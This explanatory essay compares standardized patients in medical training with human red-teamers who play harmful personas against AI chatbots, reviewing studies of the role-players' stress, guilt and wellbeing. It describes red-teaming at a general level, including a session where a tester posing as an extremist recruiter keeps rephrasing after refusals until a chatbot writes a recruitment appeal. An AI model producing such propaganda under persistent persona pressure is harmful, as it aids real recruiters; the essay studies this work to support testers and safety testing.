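# What standardized patient programs can teach human red-teamers who play harmful personas

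## What do standardized patients and red-teamers do?

A standardized patient, or SP, is a person trained to portray a patient realistically and repeatably. Medical students and other health workers practise on SPs before they treat real patients, and medical schools also use SPs to test them. A red-teamer tries to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the fault. Some red-teamers do this by typing what an extremist, an abuser, a person in crisis or someone else might type. Both kinds of role-player repeatedly spend working hours playing other people, often people who are in trouble or frightening. Medical schools have organized such work since the 1960s, while AI companies made it routine only after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

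### The first standardized patient

Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, introduced the first standardized patient to his students in 1963. UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* traces the idea to three experiences. As a chief resident in New York, Barrows worked under a physician who watched every student examine a patient from beginning to end, because nobody else was watching them. Later, he selected patients for the neurology board examination, and one of them complained of a hostile doctor who had examined him uncomfortably. In revenge, the patient had moved his Babinski sign, a big-toe reflex that points to nerve damage, from one foot to the other. Then, while making films about the neurological examination, Barrows noticed that the artist's model who posed for them had learned a good deal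 of neurology, and he thought he might be able to teach her to act as a patient.

The model, Rose McWilliams, played "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis. Barrows based the case on a real patient at the Los Angeles County Hospital. He coached McWilliams to show the patient's paralysis, abnormal reflexes, loss of sensation, blind eye and anxiety. After each encounter she filled in a checklist of what the student had done, and SPs still do this.

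Barrows and his colleague Stephen Abrahamson published the first article on the method in 1964, which is probably why some sources date its beginning to that year. Many doctors disliked it. One comment on the debut was "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School", and other medical schools wrote to the dean to complain that "actors" damaged the dignity of medical education. The dean ignored the letters, but Barrows answered every one and enclosed the article.

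*Standardized Patients in Medical Education* (2023), a literature review, found that all but eight of 195 accredited medical school campuses in the United States advertise their use of SPs. Penn Medicine's *Acting Sick* reports that one programme had more than 200 SPs and 10,000 remote encounters with medical students in one year of the COVID-19 pandemic. SPs now also play relatives, clients and health workers, and they train vets and social workers as well as doctors.

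### Examinations, teaching and the stage

Barrows first used the term "programmed patient" and later "simulated patient". The word "standardized" came into use as schools began using the method for testing, according to the Association of Standardized Patient Educators (2014), the professional body for people who train SPs and run their sessions. Canada introduced a licensing examination with SPs in 1992, and the United States began testing graduating medical students' clinical skills this way in 2004.

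Many people use "standardized patient" and "simulated patient" interchangeably. *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017) places them at two ends of a continuum. At one end are high-stakes examinations, where standardization gives every candidate a fair and equal chance. Each SP behaves the same way with every candidate, and all the SPs who play a role behave alike. At the other end is teaching, where a simulated patient can respond to the individual learner.

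A standardized patient's instructions can be very detailed. *Playing Sick* (Pate and Ricardo, 2016) describes SP training at a medical school in Georgia, where a standardized patient may have to mention her father's heart condition the first time a student asks about family history, and her grandfather's cancer only if the student asks again. A simulated patient instead receives the facts of the case, including the patient's education and social position, and improvises. In one teaching case, medical students had to confront a patient about alcohol abuse. Some of the theatre students who played the patient became argumentative. One cried, and the medical student did not know how to go on.

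Pate and Ricardo want encounters that can go wrong in this way, and they compare the alternative to a flight simulator that never crashes. They argue that improvisation raises role fidelity, or how closely a portrayal matches the kind of person it represents. They also admit that it is hard for an examiner to score two students who have met two different patients. Their evidence is their own experience in one programme, though, and the choice is less stark than they suggest, since Patty Dugger had fixed symptoms and a checklist as well as a real woman's fears.

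An SP need not be a professional actor, and the standards distinguish the job from stage acting even when a professional does it. Lewis and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose. A stage actor carries out the aims of a playwright or director to entertain an audience, while an SP works as part of an educational team to support the learner's goals. The SP therefore has to observe while performing, since she may have to complete an assessment afterwards or tell the student how the encounter felt from the patient's side. Penn Medicine trains its SPs to base such feedback on observable behaviour, for example by saying "You were tapping your pen a lot" instead of "You seemed nervous".

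Wanting to help the learner can also interfere with playing the patient. Pate and Ricardo's first volunteers were retired people, some over 80, and at first many wanted so much to connect with the young doctors that they broke character to comfort them. When asked for their objective in the scene, many said it was to help the students learn. Ricardo taught them to pursue what the patient would want, such as an explanation of a test result or redress for an error. An SP therefore pursues the patient's aims in the scene while still aiming, as a teacher, to help the student learn. A red-teamer who plays a malicious user also has two sets of aims, the persona's and their own, but these are opposed.

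### What AI red-teaming is and who does it

The US military coined the term "red-teaming" for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy and probed for weaknesses. The team was "red" because the presumed enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for staged break-ins. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that with generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, the term increasingly means provoking a model into hateful, dangerous or false answers before a user does.

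Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator, divides a red-teaming exercise into four stages. An organization first assembles a team and sets its objectives. The team then writes prompts, the messages a user enters, and gives them to the model. Next it analyses the answers, often by calculating the share of prompts that led to harmful output. The organization then acts on the results, for instance by retraining the model or adding a filter. Experts told Ofcom that firms eager to release a product sometimes skip this last stage.

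Ofcom contrasts red-teaming with benchmark tests, which use the same predetermined prompts for every model. For example, the Christchurch Call Foundation used a recent benchmark, Elevate, to examine the risk of radicalization in 11 chatbots (Jankowicz, 2026, *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*). Red-teamers can change course when an answer looks promising, but their results are hard to compare across models. Medical educators face the same trade-off between flexibility and comparability. A benchmark has the strengths of an examination with a standardized patient, while a red-teaming session is closer to a lesson with a simulated patient.

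The people who do the work have little in common. Large companies employ permanent red teams, and they also bring in contractors, academic experts and crowd workers, who take on small paid tasks online. Ofcom collected some figures:

- Meta used 350 people to test its Llama 2 model, of whom only about 20 were an internal team.
- OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4, for 10 to 40 hours each, at a reported rate of about $100 an hour.
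- Anthropic paid 324 crowd workers $15 to $20 an hour over eight months.

Volunteers also take part. Gillespie and colleagues recount that more than 2,000 of them tried to provoke language models at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023. Outside experts are still involved in 2026. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft alliance that works with universities, researchers and regional specialists. Firms also use software to generate prompts and sort the answers, so people often do only part of the job.

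### Playing a persona, attacking a system, reviewing content

A harmful persona is a malicious or dangerous user whom a red-teamer pretends to be. Gillespie and colleagues break the work into three steps. The red-teamer assumes the persona of, say, an online harasser or a terrorist, plans how that person might misuse the system, and judges the output for harm. Red-teamers also play users who mean no harm, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. These roles are very close to an SP's, because both test whether the other party treats a vulnerable person well.

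Plenty of red-teaming involves no persona. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Two who worked for outside contractors saw the job mainly as a search for security flaws. A university researcher generated his prompts with optimization algorithms, which required mathematics but no character. This kind of technical attack exploits how a system processes its input, while a persona tests how the system treats a person, and the red-teamer has to supply that person's motives and vocabulary.

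Content moderators, who review what other people have posted and flag whatever breaks a platform's rules, see much of the same material, but red-teamers also help create the material they review. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this work "interactional labor", a cycle of simulating a malicious actor, anticipating harms, documenting them and starting again. One person may hold several of these jobs. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who worked with harmful content, and of the nine who did red-teaming, four also moderated and labelled content. The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such material, whereas most of the 67 spent 30 to 40.

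Adversarial data generation means writing difficult or harmful inputs by hand to train or test a model. It overlaps with red-teaming. In an early example, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's crowd workers tried to make a chatbot behave badly in a Red Team Task and assessed finished conversations in a Review Task. They wrote nearly 40,000 prompts. A red-teamer looking for a fault can stop once it is recorded, but a developer who wants the text itself needs many varied examples, and a failed attempt may be as useful as a successful one. The writer may not even need a live model to reply, and can write the harmful user's lines alone.

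### An examination day and a red-teaming session

Imagine an SP who plays a patient with appendicitis on an examination day. She has learned her script. In *The Empathy Exams*, Leslie Jamison (2014) describes the scripts she received as an SP, which ran to ten or twelve pages and covered how to express the pain as well as where it was. The SP puts on a paper gown and waits on the examination table. When a student asks what is wrong, she tells him as much as the script allows and keeps the rest until he asks for it. As he examines her abdomen, she winces when he presses where the script says it hurts.

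The student knows that the SP is acting and that he is being graded. WHYY's *Bedside manner 101 for Drexel med students* describes ten such examinations at Drexel University, all visible at once through glass, which end when a voice from above says "Please close all stations". The SP records what the student did, then gets back on the table for the next student and presents her pain as if for the first time. If she is tired by the afternoon and volunteers a detail that the morning's students had to ask for, the later students have an easier examination. On a teaching day she would have more freedom, and after the encounter she could drop the role and talk with the student about it.

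A red-teamer testing whether a chatbot would help an extremist recruiter would start by reading, before typing anything in character. One worker in Zhang and colleagues' study had to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn how people talk there, and then brought the language back to the team. An in-house red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that he starts his day by researching new threats, then meets to design the tests and sets up a test environment.

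The red-teamer writes as a man with a cause who wants help recruiting lonely young people. When the chatbot refuses, he stays in the role, tries another approach, and checks each answer for signs that the chatbot might comply. He cannot prepare much in advance because each message depends on the last reply. He also has to judge how long a real recruiter would keep trying. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to fix a weakness that takes more than 20 exchanges to expose, because ordinary users rarely continue that long.

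If the chatbot finally writes a persuasive appeal, the session has succeeded. The red-teamer must then step out of the persona to read the appeal, decide how harmful it is, and record how he obtained it. He reports the fault, perhaps suggests a remedy, and either plays the recruiter again or moves on to another persona.

| | Standardized patient | Red-teamer with a harmful persona |
|---|---|---|
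| Who is on the other side | A student or health worker, who usually knows that the patient is acting | An AI model |
| What the session produces | Practice and feedback, or a completed checklist | A transcript, a report and, if the attempt works, harmful text |
| Who benefits | The learner and the learner's future patients | The developer and the people whom the system might otherwise harm |
| How far the role is scripted | Closely in examinations, loosely in teaching | Often only an aim and a type of user, sometimes a list of prepared prompts |

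Standardized patients and red-teamers both have to step out of character when the work is over. De-roling means taking deliberate steps to leave a role and return to being oneself. Debriefing means talking through a session afterwards, here for the role-player's benefit rather than for the student's grade or the developer's report. Pendse and colleagues, who draw on the practice of actors, write that a performer reflects on what it was like to play the role during debriefing and on who she is without it during de-roling.

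A script can't remove the difference shown in the table's second row. An SP who does her job well helps train a student, while a red-teamer who does his well gets a model to produce harmful material, such as extremist propaganda. Researchers on red-teaming have therefore borrowed the term "moral injury" from the study of war and violence. It means lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong.

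## How does playing distressed patients affect standardized patients?

SPs who play dying or suicidal patients may go home exhausted or in tears, even though the role hurts nobody and usually teaches the student something. Researchers have studied how simulating patients affects actors since at least 1975, mostly by surveying SPs or interviewing them, alone or in groups. Many of the SPs in these studies had stress symptoms, usually mild and brief, and many also found that the work made them more confident with their own doctors. Whether a few SPs suffer lasting harm is much less clear, because hardly anyone has followed SPs for long or sought out those who quit.

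### Symptoms during and after a role

Psychiatric roles were an early concern. In a pilot survey reported in 1999, 11 of 16 SPs who played emotionally intense roles described mental or physical effects that persisted after the performance. The researchers then held four focus groups of nine SPs each. All 36 participants reported some effect, which sometimes lasted several days. However, focus groups are better at showing what can happen than how often it happens, because an SP who has just heard colleagues describe their reactions may find it easier to remember her own, or harder to say she had none.

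A better estimate comes from Maastricht University in the Netherlands, where medical students practise on SPs throughout their first four years. Some SPs had told their trainers about unpleasant symptoms, so van Dalen, Rethans and Bokken (2004), in *Performance-related stress symptoms in simulated patients*, sent an anonymous questionnaire to everyone who had performed there during one year. Of those who replied, 73% had experienced stress symptoms, with a mean of four symptoms per SP. The researchers had not expected so many, but the symptoms were mild, at 2.2 on a five-point scale.

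The response rate was 84%, which is high for a survey of this kind. Even if none of the SPs who didn't respond had symptoms, about 61% of all the SPs would have had some, so a few unhappy people who wanted to complain cannot explain the result. But the researchers had no comparison group, and teachers or receptionists might report just as many stress symptoms after a day's work.

SPs sometimes report physical symptoms that match the role they played. Rybak, Decavele and colleagues (2025), in *When simulation becomes physical*, followed SPs through three practical examinations at Sorbonne University in Paris. At the end of the day, and again a week later, they asked about new physical symptoms related to the scripted illness, such as abdominal pain in someone who had played a patient with an abdominal aneurysm. On the day, 12% reported such symptoms, and 11% reported them during the following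 week. Of the 180 SPs who answered both times, 37 (about one in five) reported symptoms at least once, and only five reported them both times. The median intensity on the day was 30 out of 100, and three people saw a doctor.

This method may exaggerate the problem. Two of the three questions asked about symptoms that specialists had chosen to fit the case, and the SPs decided for themselves whether a sensation was related to the role. Some people have a stomach ache in any given week, and an SP who has spent a day describing one to students may notice her own more. Still, the SPs who had symptoms on the day were more likely than the others to have found the role-play uncomfortable (31% against 11%), which suggests that at least some of the symptoms were related to the role.

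### Why some roles and sessions are harder

The Maastricht researchers held focus groups with 35 SPs to find out what made the effects worse. *The impact of simulation on people who act as simulated patients* (Bokken, Van Dalen and Rethans, 2006) reports that most of the SPs had experienced negative effects, but that these were short-lived and did not spoil their enjoyment of the work. The SPs regarded the effects as part of a strenuous job. They thought the effects depended on the role's emotional complexity, how many times they performed it in a row, how long they had between performances, giving feedback, their own experience and the students.

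These explanations are plausible, but they come from the SPs themselves. The earlier survey at the same university found no significant correlation between symptoms and any of the factors the researchers thought might influence them. There is little data on possible causes such as repetition. Rybak and colleagues point out that researchers rarely study how many times an SP performs a role in a day, and they propose a simple experiment of doubling the number to see whether the symptoms increase.

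There is better evidence that personal history matters. In Paris, SPs who had personally experienced an illness or situation like the one they played had about three times the odds of developing matching symptoms, after adjustment for other factors. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 7 times the odds. About a fifth of the SPs had such a history. SPs who worried more about their health before the examination also had more symptoms. Overall scores on two questionnaires about sensing signals from one's own body had no significant link with symptoms, although the researchers had expected more symptoms in people in whom this sense was impaired.

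Some actors react badly to playing distressed patients. In Bogotá, eight actors played victims of sexual violence and lesbian, gay, bisexual, trans and intersex patients for health workers who had just completed courses on caring for these groups. For *Experiences of Standardized Patients in LGBTI Population and Victims of Sexual Violence*, Aguiar-Martínez, Díaz-Amado and colleagues (2023) interviewed six of the actors for two hours. One went home and cried on three Saturdays, and one had a panic attack during a consultation. Some struggled to let go of the character after a session, especially when the sessions were long and repetitive. Some of the actors belonged to the groups they portrayed, and they connected their stronger reactions with their own experiences.

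Both the script and the learners' responses upset the actors. One actor recalled describing a rape and hearing "Perfect" in reply. Another, who had played one half of a lesbian couple, could not forget a doctor's remark that he had expected something more serious. Even though the rape was fictional, the actor faced real indifference while playing someone who badly needed help. An SP educator can choose a script with care and still not control this source of distress, because the learners are still being taught how to respond well.

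SPs elsewhere also describe being affected by the people opposite them. Shange-Goba and Willemse (2025), in *Experiences of simulated patients in clinical skills laboratory*, interviewed eight women who worked with nursing students in South Africa's Western Cape. The women felt tired and agitated after scenarios that were difficult or resembled their own lives, and some students treated them disrespectfully. Wiechula, Chur-Hansen and Davies (2024), in *Experiences of Simulated Patients Involved in Difficult Conversations*, interviewed 12 SPs in Adelaide whose roles regularly involved receiving bad news or discussing subjects such as mental illness and drug use. These SPs, by contrast, worried mainly about students who became distressed. One said that an SP can read a case beforehand and turn it down, whereas a student has to go through with it.

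Eleven of the 12 in Adelaide were trained actors, and they credited their training with helping them separate themselves from a character. One said that amateurs booked for a whole day of stressful scenarios sometimes could not continue after four hours. The only participant without acting training did not feel comfortable with emotionally demanding roles and did not believe they could keep the character's distress at a distance. However, professional actors have a reason to recommend their own profession, and the study could not compare them with amateurs. Experience does not always protect an SP either. One participant told of a colleague who had played a palliative care patient for years until one day "it just hit differently", and he thought he could never do it again.

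How employers treat SPs can also affect them. One SP in the same study had worked for a company that gave her no structure and no character to play. She drew on something too personal, which was also too much for another woman in the session. When she told the company she needed support, it refused. Another participant remembered a university where nobody briefed the SPs or contacted them before or after the work. Participants described these experiences from the relative safety of an accredited centre with regular training, so the researchers learned about bad workplaces only second-hand.

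Some of the discomfort comes from outside the role. *Standardized patients' experience of participating in medical students' education* (Ghorbani, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 SPs in Tehran. They felt valuable to the students, but many felt guilty about accepting money for teaching, which they thought people should do for free. They also feared that others would think they were poor. A 66-year-old had heard about the work from a niece, who asked for it to be kept secret. This guilt differs from moral injury because it was about the fee, not anything the SPs did in character.

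### Stress symptoms and burnout

Burnout is exhaustion and detachment that build up at work over a longer period. An SP might be tense after a performance without being close to burnout, and at Maastricht the SPs' symptoms did not correlate significantly with their scores on a burnout scale.

Researchers surveyed 76 SPs about burnout, mindfulness and positive reappraisal to look for traits that might protect them from burnout. Mindfulness means paying attention to one's present thoughts and feelings without judging them, and positive reappraisal means finding something good or useful in a difficult experience. SPs who scored higher on either trait tended to have lower burnout scores, with correlations of −0.50 for mindfulness and −0.53 for positive reappraisal. Together, the two traits accounted for 31% of the variation in burnout scores.

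Positive reappraisal alone could account for about 28 of those 31 percentage points, based on the square of its correlation with burnout. Once the researchers added it to the model, mindfulness no longer had a statistically significant link with burnout. They concluded that mindful SPs burn out less because they are better at reappraising what happens to them, and recommended teaching both skills.

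The recommendation goes further than the evidence. The SPs answered all the questions in one questionnaire, so the influence may run the other way, with burnout making it harder to see anything good in a painful role. The researchers also didn't train anyone and then check whether burnout fell. The remaining 69% of the variance could reflect anything else, including the roles, the hours and the employer. This result is not a good enough reason for a programme to teach its SPs mindfulness and leave the schedule alone.

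### Teenagers who play depressed or suicidal patients

Some of the most careful studies concern teenagers, perhaps because an adult who asks a 15-year-old to play a suicidal patient has to justify it to parents and ethics committees. *A systematic review* (Gamble, Bearman and Nestel, 2016) covers 15 studies of children and adolescents as SPs, with four to 24 young SPs per study.

In a Canadian trial from 2002, Hanson and colleagues randomly assigned secondary school students to a low-stress role, a high-stress role or a control group for a psychiatry examination. The students first had to pass job and psychological screenings. Afterwards, standard questionnaires showed no change in their self-image or behaviour. Their parents reported no adverse effects and noticed a small gain in self-confidence and responsibility. But the teenagers themselves reported some trouble with friends, parents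 and schoolwork, and disliked being asked sexually explicit questions, so the questionnaires and parents' reports evidently did not capture some effects.

In *Effects Associated with Adolescent Standardized Patient Simulation of Depression and Suicidal Ideation* (2007), Hanson and colleagues had 24 adolescents aged 14 to 17 play either a suicidal patient or an ordinary paediatric role. Before anyone performed, the researchers held an information session, screened the volunteers and trained them as a group. They also involved a mental health specialist, taught ways to relieve stress and provided debriefing. The teenagers' scores on scales of suicidal thoughts and depression did not worsen between the beginning and end of the study, but the suicidal role provoked negative reactions, including two reports of brief depression.

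Playing such roles may also make them less uncomfortable. In a related trial, which Gamble and colleagues summarize, teenagers who had played a patient with a mental illness expected to feel more at ease in later roles that carried a stigma. The researchers suspected that some of the discomfort came from the stigma and not from the sadness of the part. The result is encouraging, but the teenagers may not feel as comfortable in later roles as they expected.

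Another Canadian group, Blake and colleagues (2006), studied 11 girls aged 13 to 15 who played patients with risky habits, and compared them with six girls who did not. The researchers interviewed the girls beforehand and gave them questionnaires on behaviour and self-image. Neither group scored in the range of clinical concern. The girls who played the patients each conducted about ten interviews of an hour or more. They grew attached to the adult SPs who played their mothers, which seems to have protected them. They also wanted to come out of character before giving feedback, so that the students would not think they were risk-takers themselves. The work came to feel less glamorous and more like a job, but the girls thought they had benefited, and their parents saw no new interest in taking risks.

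Programmes disagree about whether young SPs should play roles close to their own experience. One American programme hired only children who had never had the condition in the script. In the Netherlands, adolescents found such roles easier to play, and researchers built roles around their lives. The Paris figures support the American approach, at least where the experience was an illness. A familiar role may be easier to play and still be more likely to produce symptoms, so how natural a part feels to the SP is a poor test of whether it is safe.

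Gamble and colleagues conclude that adolescents who play distressed patients feel temporary discomfort, and that nobody has found evidence of long-term harm. These teenagers had passed a screening and, in the riskiest study, had a specialist at hand, so a programme that recruits whoever is available should not expect the same result. Younger children may also react differently. In a study of seven children aged six to 18, the effects were mainly good for the older ones but mixed for the younger ones.

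### What SPs gain from the work

SPs often say the work has changed them for the better. For *Effect of simulating on standardized patients* (1995), Woodward and Gliva-McConvey invited 59 SPs to focus groups, and 37 came. These SPs said they had become better communicators, more tolerant of other people and more balanced in their view of health professionals. They also said that playing someone in an unfamiliar situation had taught them about their own reactions. The researchers still wanted programmes to select and debrief SPs more carefully.

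Many SPs use what they learn from the role when they see their own doctors. Simmenroth-Nayda, Marx and colleagues (2016), in *Working as simulated patient has effects on real patient life*, interviewed 14 SPs at the medical school in Göttingen, Germany. The SPs paid closer attention in their own consultations, better understood why doctors ask what they ask, and dared to say more. One of them, a 68-year-old woman with a chronic disease, told her doctor that she had expected more attention when she arrived with a pounding heart. She said she would not have had the courage to do this before she became an SP.

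One woman's change was more dramatic. More than 30 years earlier, after her caesarean, a gynaecologist had brought students to her bedside and shouted at her not to make such a fuss. She had been terrified of hospitals ever since. Her work as an SP regularly took her back to the same hospital, and she estimated that her fear had fallen by about 70%. The acting may not explain all of the improvement, because repeated visits to a feared place can reduce fear without any role-play.

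The Göttingen researchers found no negative effects, which seems to contradict the Maastricht results. They reasonably explain this by their SPs' comparatively easy roles, which mostly involved giving a medical history, with no physical examinations or complex cases. A member of the research team had also trained and supervised the SPs for years, so any who had been unhappy might have hesitated to say so in the interviews. Benefits and symptoms can also occur in the same person. Eight experienced SPs at Ghent University in Belgium said they felt happy and content after performances, but they also described stress, exhaustion and sleeping problems.

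### Does any of the harm last?

The most widely cited reassurance comes from a 2016 review of 67 studies, which covered SPs of all ages and real patients who teach by talking about their own illnesses. The reviewers found that SPs might be anxious, exhausted or physically uncomfortable immediately after a simulation, but that the literature appeared to show no long-lasting effects. They judged that the benefits outweighed the known risks, but noted that the literature had significant limitations.

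One study that the review cites makes it harder to assume that every effect wears off in a few days. In *Effect of emotionally complex roles on HIV-related simulated patients*, Triviño, Ferrer and colleagues (2013) questioned 10 SPs immediately after they had played HIV-related roles and again a year later, when they also held a focus group. The roles affected the SPs emotionally, behaviourally and physically, and still influenced how they saw their own health and risk a year later. This influence need not be harmful. It leaves SPs worse off if they merely worry more, but those who gain a more accurate idea of the risk of HIV may take better care.

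A more general problem is that the studies are small. If a study follows 24 SPs and finds no lasting harm, the true rate could still be as high as 12%, because even at that rate about one in twenty groups of that size would have no cases. If the true rate were 1%, nearly four out of five such studies would find no cases, yet a programme with 200 SPs would have about two people with lasting harm. Small studies can rule out lasting harm as the usual result of the work, but they provide little evidence about uncommon harm.

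*Developing Simulated and Virtual Patients in Psychological Assessment* (2023) describes a project with 294 simulations and no reported negative consequences. This is limited evidence about SPs in general, because the figure counts performances rather than performers, and the performers were clinical psychologists and psychotherapists. The researchers chose them over actors because they thought actors might have trouble leaving the roles of seriously disturbed patients. The clinicians were trained to handle difficult emotions and could withdraw at any time. A newly hired SP who needs the income may lack that training and find it harder to withdraw.

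Many studies also leave out the people most likely to have been harmed. The eight women in the Western Cape study had each worked as SPs for at least six years. Those in the Adelaide study had worked as SPs for three to 40 years, and in Göttingen the researchers invited only SPs who had worked for more than three semesters. Someone who quit after a month because she could not sleep would not appear in any of these studies. The Maastricht survey has less of this problem because the researchers contacted everyone who had performed during the year, whether or not they intended to continue.

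Some SPs in Paris were less willing. Most of the Paris group were students in health professions, and many had to take part for their degrees. About a fifth did not want to do it again the following year, mainly because it was compulsory, according to the researchers. Their reluctance had no significant link with physical symptoms. But Rybak and colleagues collected data from 353 people and could analyse only 244 of them, and they acknowledge that those who stopped answering may have differed from those who continued. If SPs who felt worse were less likely to fill in another questionnaire, the true figures are higher.

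Studies of distress in SPs usually follow participants only briefly. The Paris study ended after a week, and the researchers doubted that they could have kept enough participants for longer. Hanson and colleagues questioned their teenagers again after three months. Some longer or larger studies examined other questions. In *Health care perceptions of the standardized patient*, Rubin and Philp (1998) drew on a five-year study of how participation affects SPs, and reported on their perceptions of health care. In *Standardized Patients' Perceptions about Their Own Health Care*, Wallach, Elnick and colleagues surveyed all 180 SPs at five medical schools on a similar subject. SPs' opinions of their health care are a poor guide to whether a role still distresses them.

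Nearly all the evidence is self-report, which can understate or overstate the effects. SPs who like the work and want more of it may play down a bad reaction, particularly if the interviewer belongs to the programme that hires them. They may also blame a role for a headache they would have had anyway. Only a few studies, mostly of adolescents, measured people before the role and compared them with others who played an easier role or none.

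An SP educator can therefore tell a new recruit that she may well feel tired or tense after a hard role, that this usually passes quickly, and that researchers have not found lasting harm. It would be wrong to tell her that lasting harm does not occur, especially if she has lived through what the script describes. To find out how often it occurs, researchers would have to enrol SPs in a study when they are hired, record which roles they play and how many times, and keep following up with them, including those who leave.

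## How does playing harmful users affect red-teamers?

Some red-teamers feel guilty about what they got a model to produce, or can't forget something it showed them. Others call the work fun. Researchers cannot yet tell how common either reaction is, because they have studied far fewer red-teamers than SPs and have seldom separated red-teamers from other people who handle harmful content. Most of the figures come from two projects. In a 2023 survey of technology workers, some participants slept badly or felt guilty about their work. In a project Anthropic published in 2022, crowd workers gave mostly positive answers.

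### Content workers in 2023

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023 for AURA, a 2025 journal paper. They studied what they call content workers: moderators, data labellers (who sort examples for training AI models) and red-teamers. They found participants through technology companies, the vendors that supply those companies with workers, and referrals. Of the nine red-teamers surveyed, only four did red-teaming and nothing else. Seven interviewees were red-teamers, and six of them also labelled data.

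The red-teamers' median was 15 hours a week, including 1.5 hours a day without a break. The study's higher figure of 30 to 40 hours applies to 41 of the 67 participants, in a sample made up mostly of moderators. Eight of the nine red-teamers worked with hate speech and eight with content about self-harm, compared with 78% of the whole sample in each case. One interviewee had to "generate and also test, moderate, and sift through" what they called the worst of the internet. The 15 hours include this reading and sifting, so they overstate the time red-teamers spent playing harmful personas.

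Participants rated their sleep between fair and good, averaging 3.5 out of 5. Across the whole sample, people tended to sleep worse if they spent more hours a week on content (a correlation of 0.36) or worked on it for longer stretches (0.43). Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation in sleep quality. Red-teamers worked in shorter stretches, which should have protected them if the same pattern holds among them, but nine people are too few to check. The content may not be the cause of the worse sleep, since people who work long days at anything may sleep badly.

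Participants rarely had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts. They rated the frequency 2.6 on average on a seven-point scale, although the answers varied enough that a few people may have had them often. Two survey participants kept going over past choices outside working hours and had intrusive thoughts and guilt about their work. Another could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts about child endangerment or severe violence. Zhang and colleagues did not identify any of the three as a red-teamer.

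Zhang and colleagues write that the better red-teamers were at the job, the worse they could feel about themselves for making the model generate harmful output. This is plausible, since success in the job means producing harmful text. But the researchers give no figures for it, and the workers they quote alongside it talk about other things. One is the worker who studied white supremacist blogs, and another spoke of "scarring [their] brain for money". Better support comes from a red-teamer who liked using a prepared list of prompts because it offered the reassurance "okay, I didn't come up with this". This person presumably minded coming up with the other prompts.

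Zhang and colleagues regard this guilt as moral injury. They later held workshops where they showed 14 content workers a list of 11 problems and asked which were accurate. Psychological and physical symptoms from generating, analysing or researching harmful content were among the six problems with the strongest agreement, while moral injury was among the three with the weakest. This is some evidence that moral injury is not a common complaint among content workers in general. It is only weak evidence about red-teamers, because the participants were mostly moderators, content designers and data annotators, and only one described themselves as an AI tester.

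All 67 survey participants had access to professional support such as therapy, and 48 had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that red-teamers underuse such support, partly because their role is so new. But if the red-teamers had used it at the same rate as the other participants, six or seven of the nine would have, and a difference of one or two people could easily be due to chance.

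The interviews help explain why some red-teamers went without support. One did not feel affected enough to use it. Another, who did the work only occasionally, found a walk or a game of Tetris enough after a disturbing image, but thought that someone who did it for six and a half hours a day might have to be forced to play Tetris. One participant said that the wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors", so some people may have had access to some support but not to the help their colleagues received.

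A fourth interviewee valued group therapy, where they learned that colleagues were having similar experiences. This red-teamer also wanted teams to include people from many backgrounds, but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect. Similarly, in the Paris study, SPs who had lived through something like the script were more likely to develop symptoms. If the warning is right, the red-teamers who are best at recognizing abuse of a particular group may also be the ones most hurt by it.

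### Anthropic's crowd workers

The 324 crowd workers who attacked Anthropic's chatbot wrote a good deal of hateful text. Discrimination and hate speech were among the five most common subjects in a sample of 1,000 conversations. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes how the researchers tried to protect these workers, after consulting people who had looked after staff exposed to harmful content at large technology companies. The researchers made no topic compulsory, and their instructions warned workers about what they might encounter and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. The instructions also recommended breaks, walks and switching to less harmful tasks.

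From surveys and informal feedback, the researchers concluded that the workers enjoyed attacking the chatbot and experienced no significant negative emotions. They published no scores to support this. The scores they did publish come from the Review Task, whose participants had not been involved in writing the conversations. Fifteen reviewers returned 49 questionnaires, in which they rated how strongly the task had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). These are some of the averages:

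| Feeling | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Attentive | 1.73 |
| Active | 1.33 |
| Inspired | 0.92 |
| Upset | 0.31 |
| Ashamed | 0.24 |
| Afraid | 0.24 |
| Hostile | 0.16 |

The reviewers were hardly upset, although their positive ratings were also modest. Their written comments were warmer, and one called the tasks "so fun". Shame is the feeling on the list closest to moral injury, but the reviewers' low score for it is unsurprising because they had just read somebody else's attacks, and the person who wrote them might have answered differently.

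Pendse and colleagues miss this distinction. They cite the survey as a measure of red-teamers' wellbeing. They also attribute guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts to red-teamers, partly based on AURA, which reported these for content workers in general. Their summary makes both the good news and the bad news about red-teamers seem better established than they are.

The workers also had reasons to be positive. The questionnaire was optional, and it reached the reviewers through the same Slack channel where Anthropic's staff gave them instructions and chatted with them. The responses were published without names, but a freelancer who hopes for more work has little to gain by complaining to the client. One commented, "Happy to do more of these." Anyone who disliked attacking the chatbot could also stop. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, and anyone who tried it once and hated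 it would have contributed very little.

### Hours, topics and the freedom to leave

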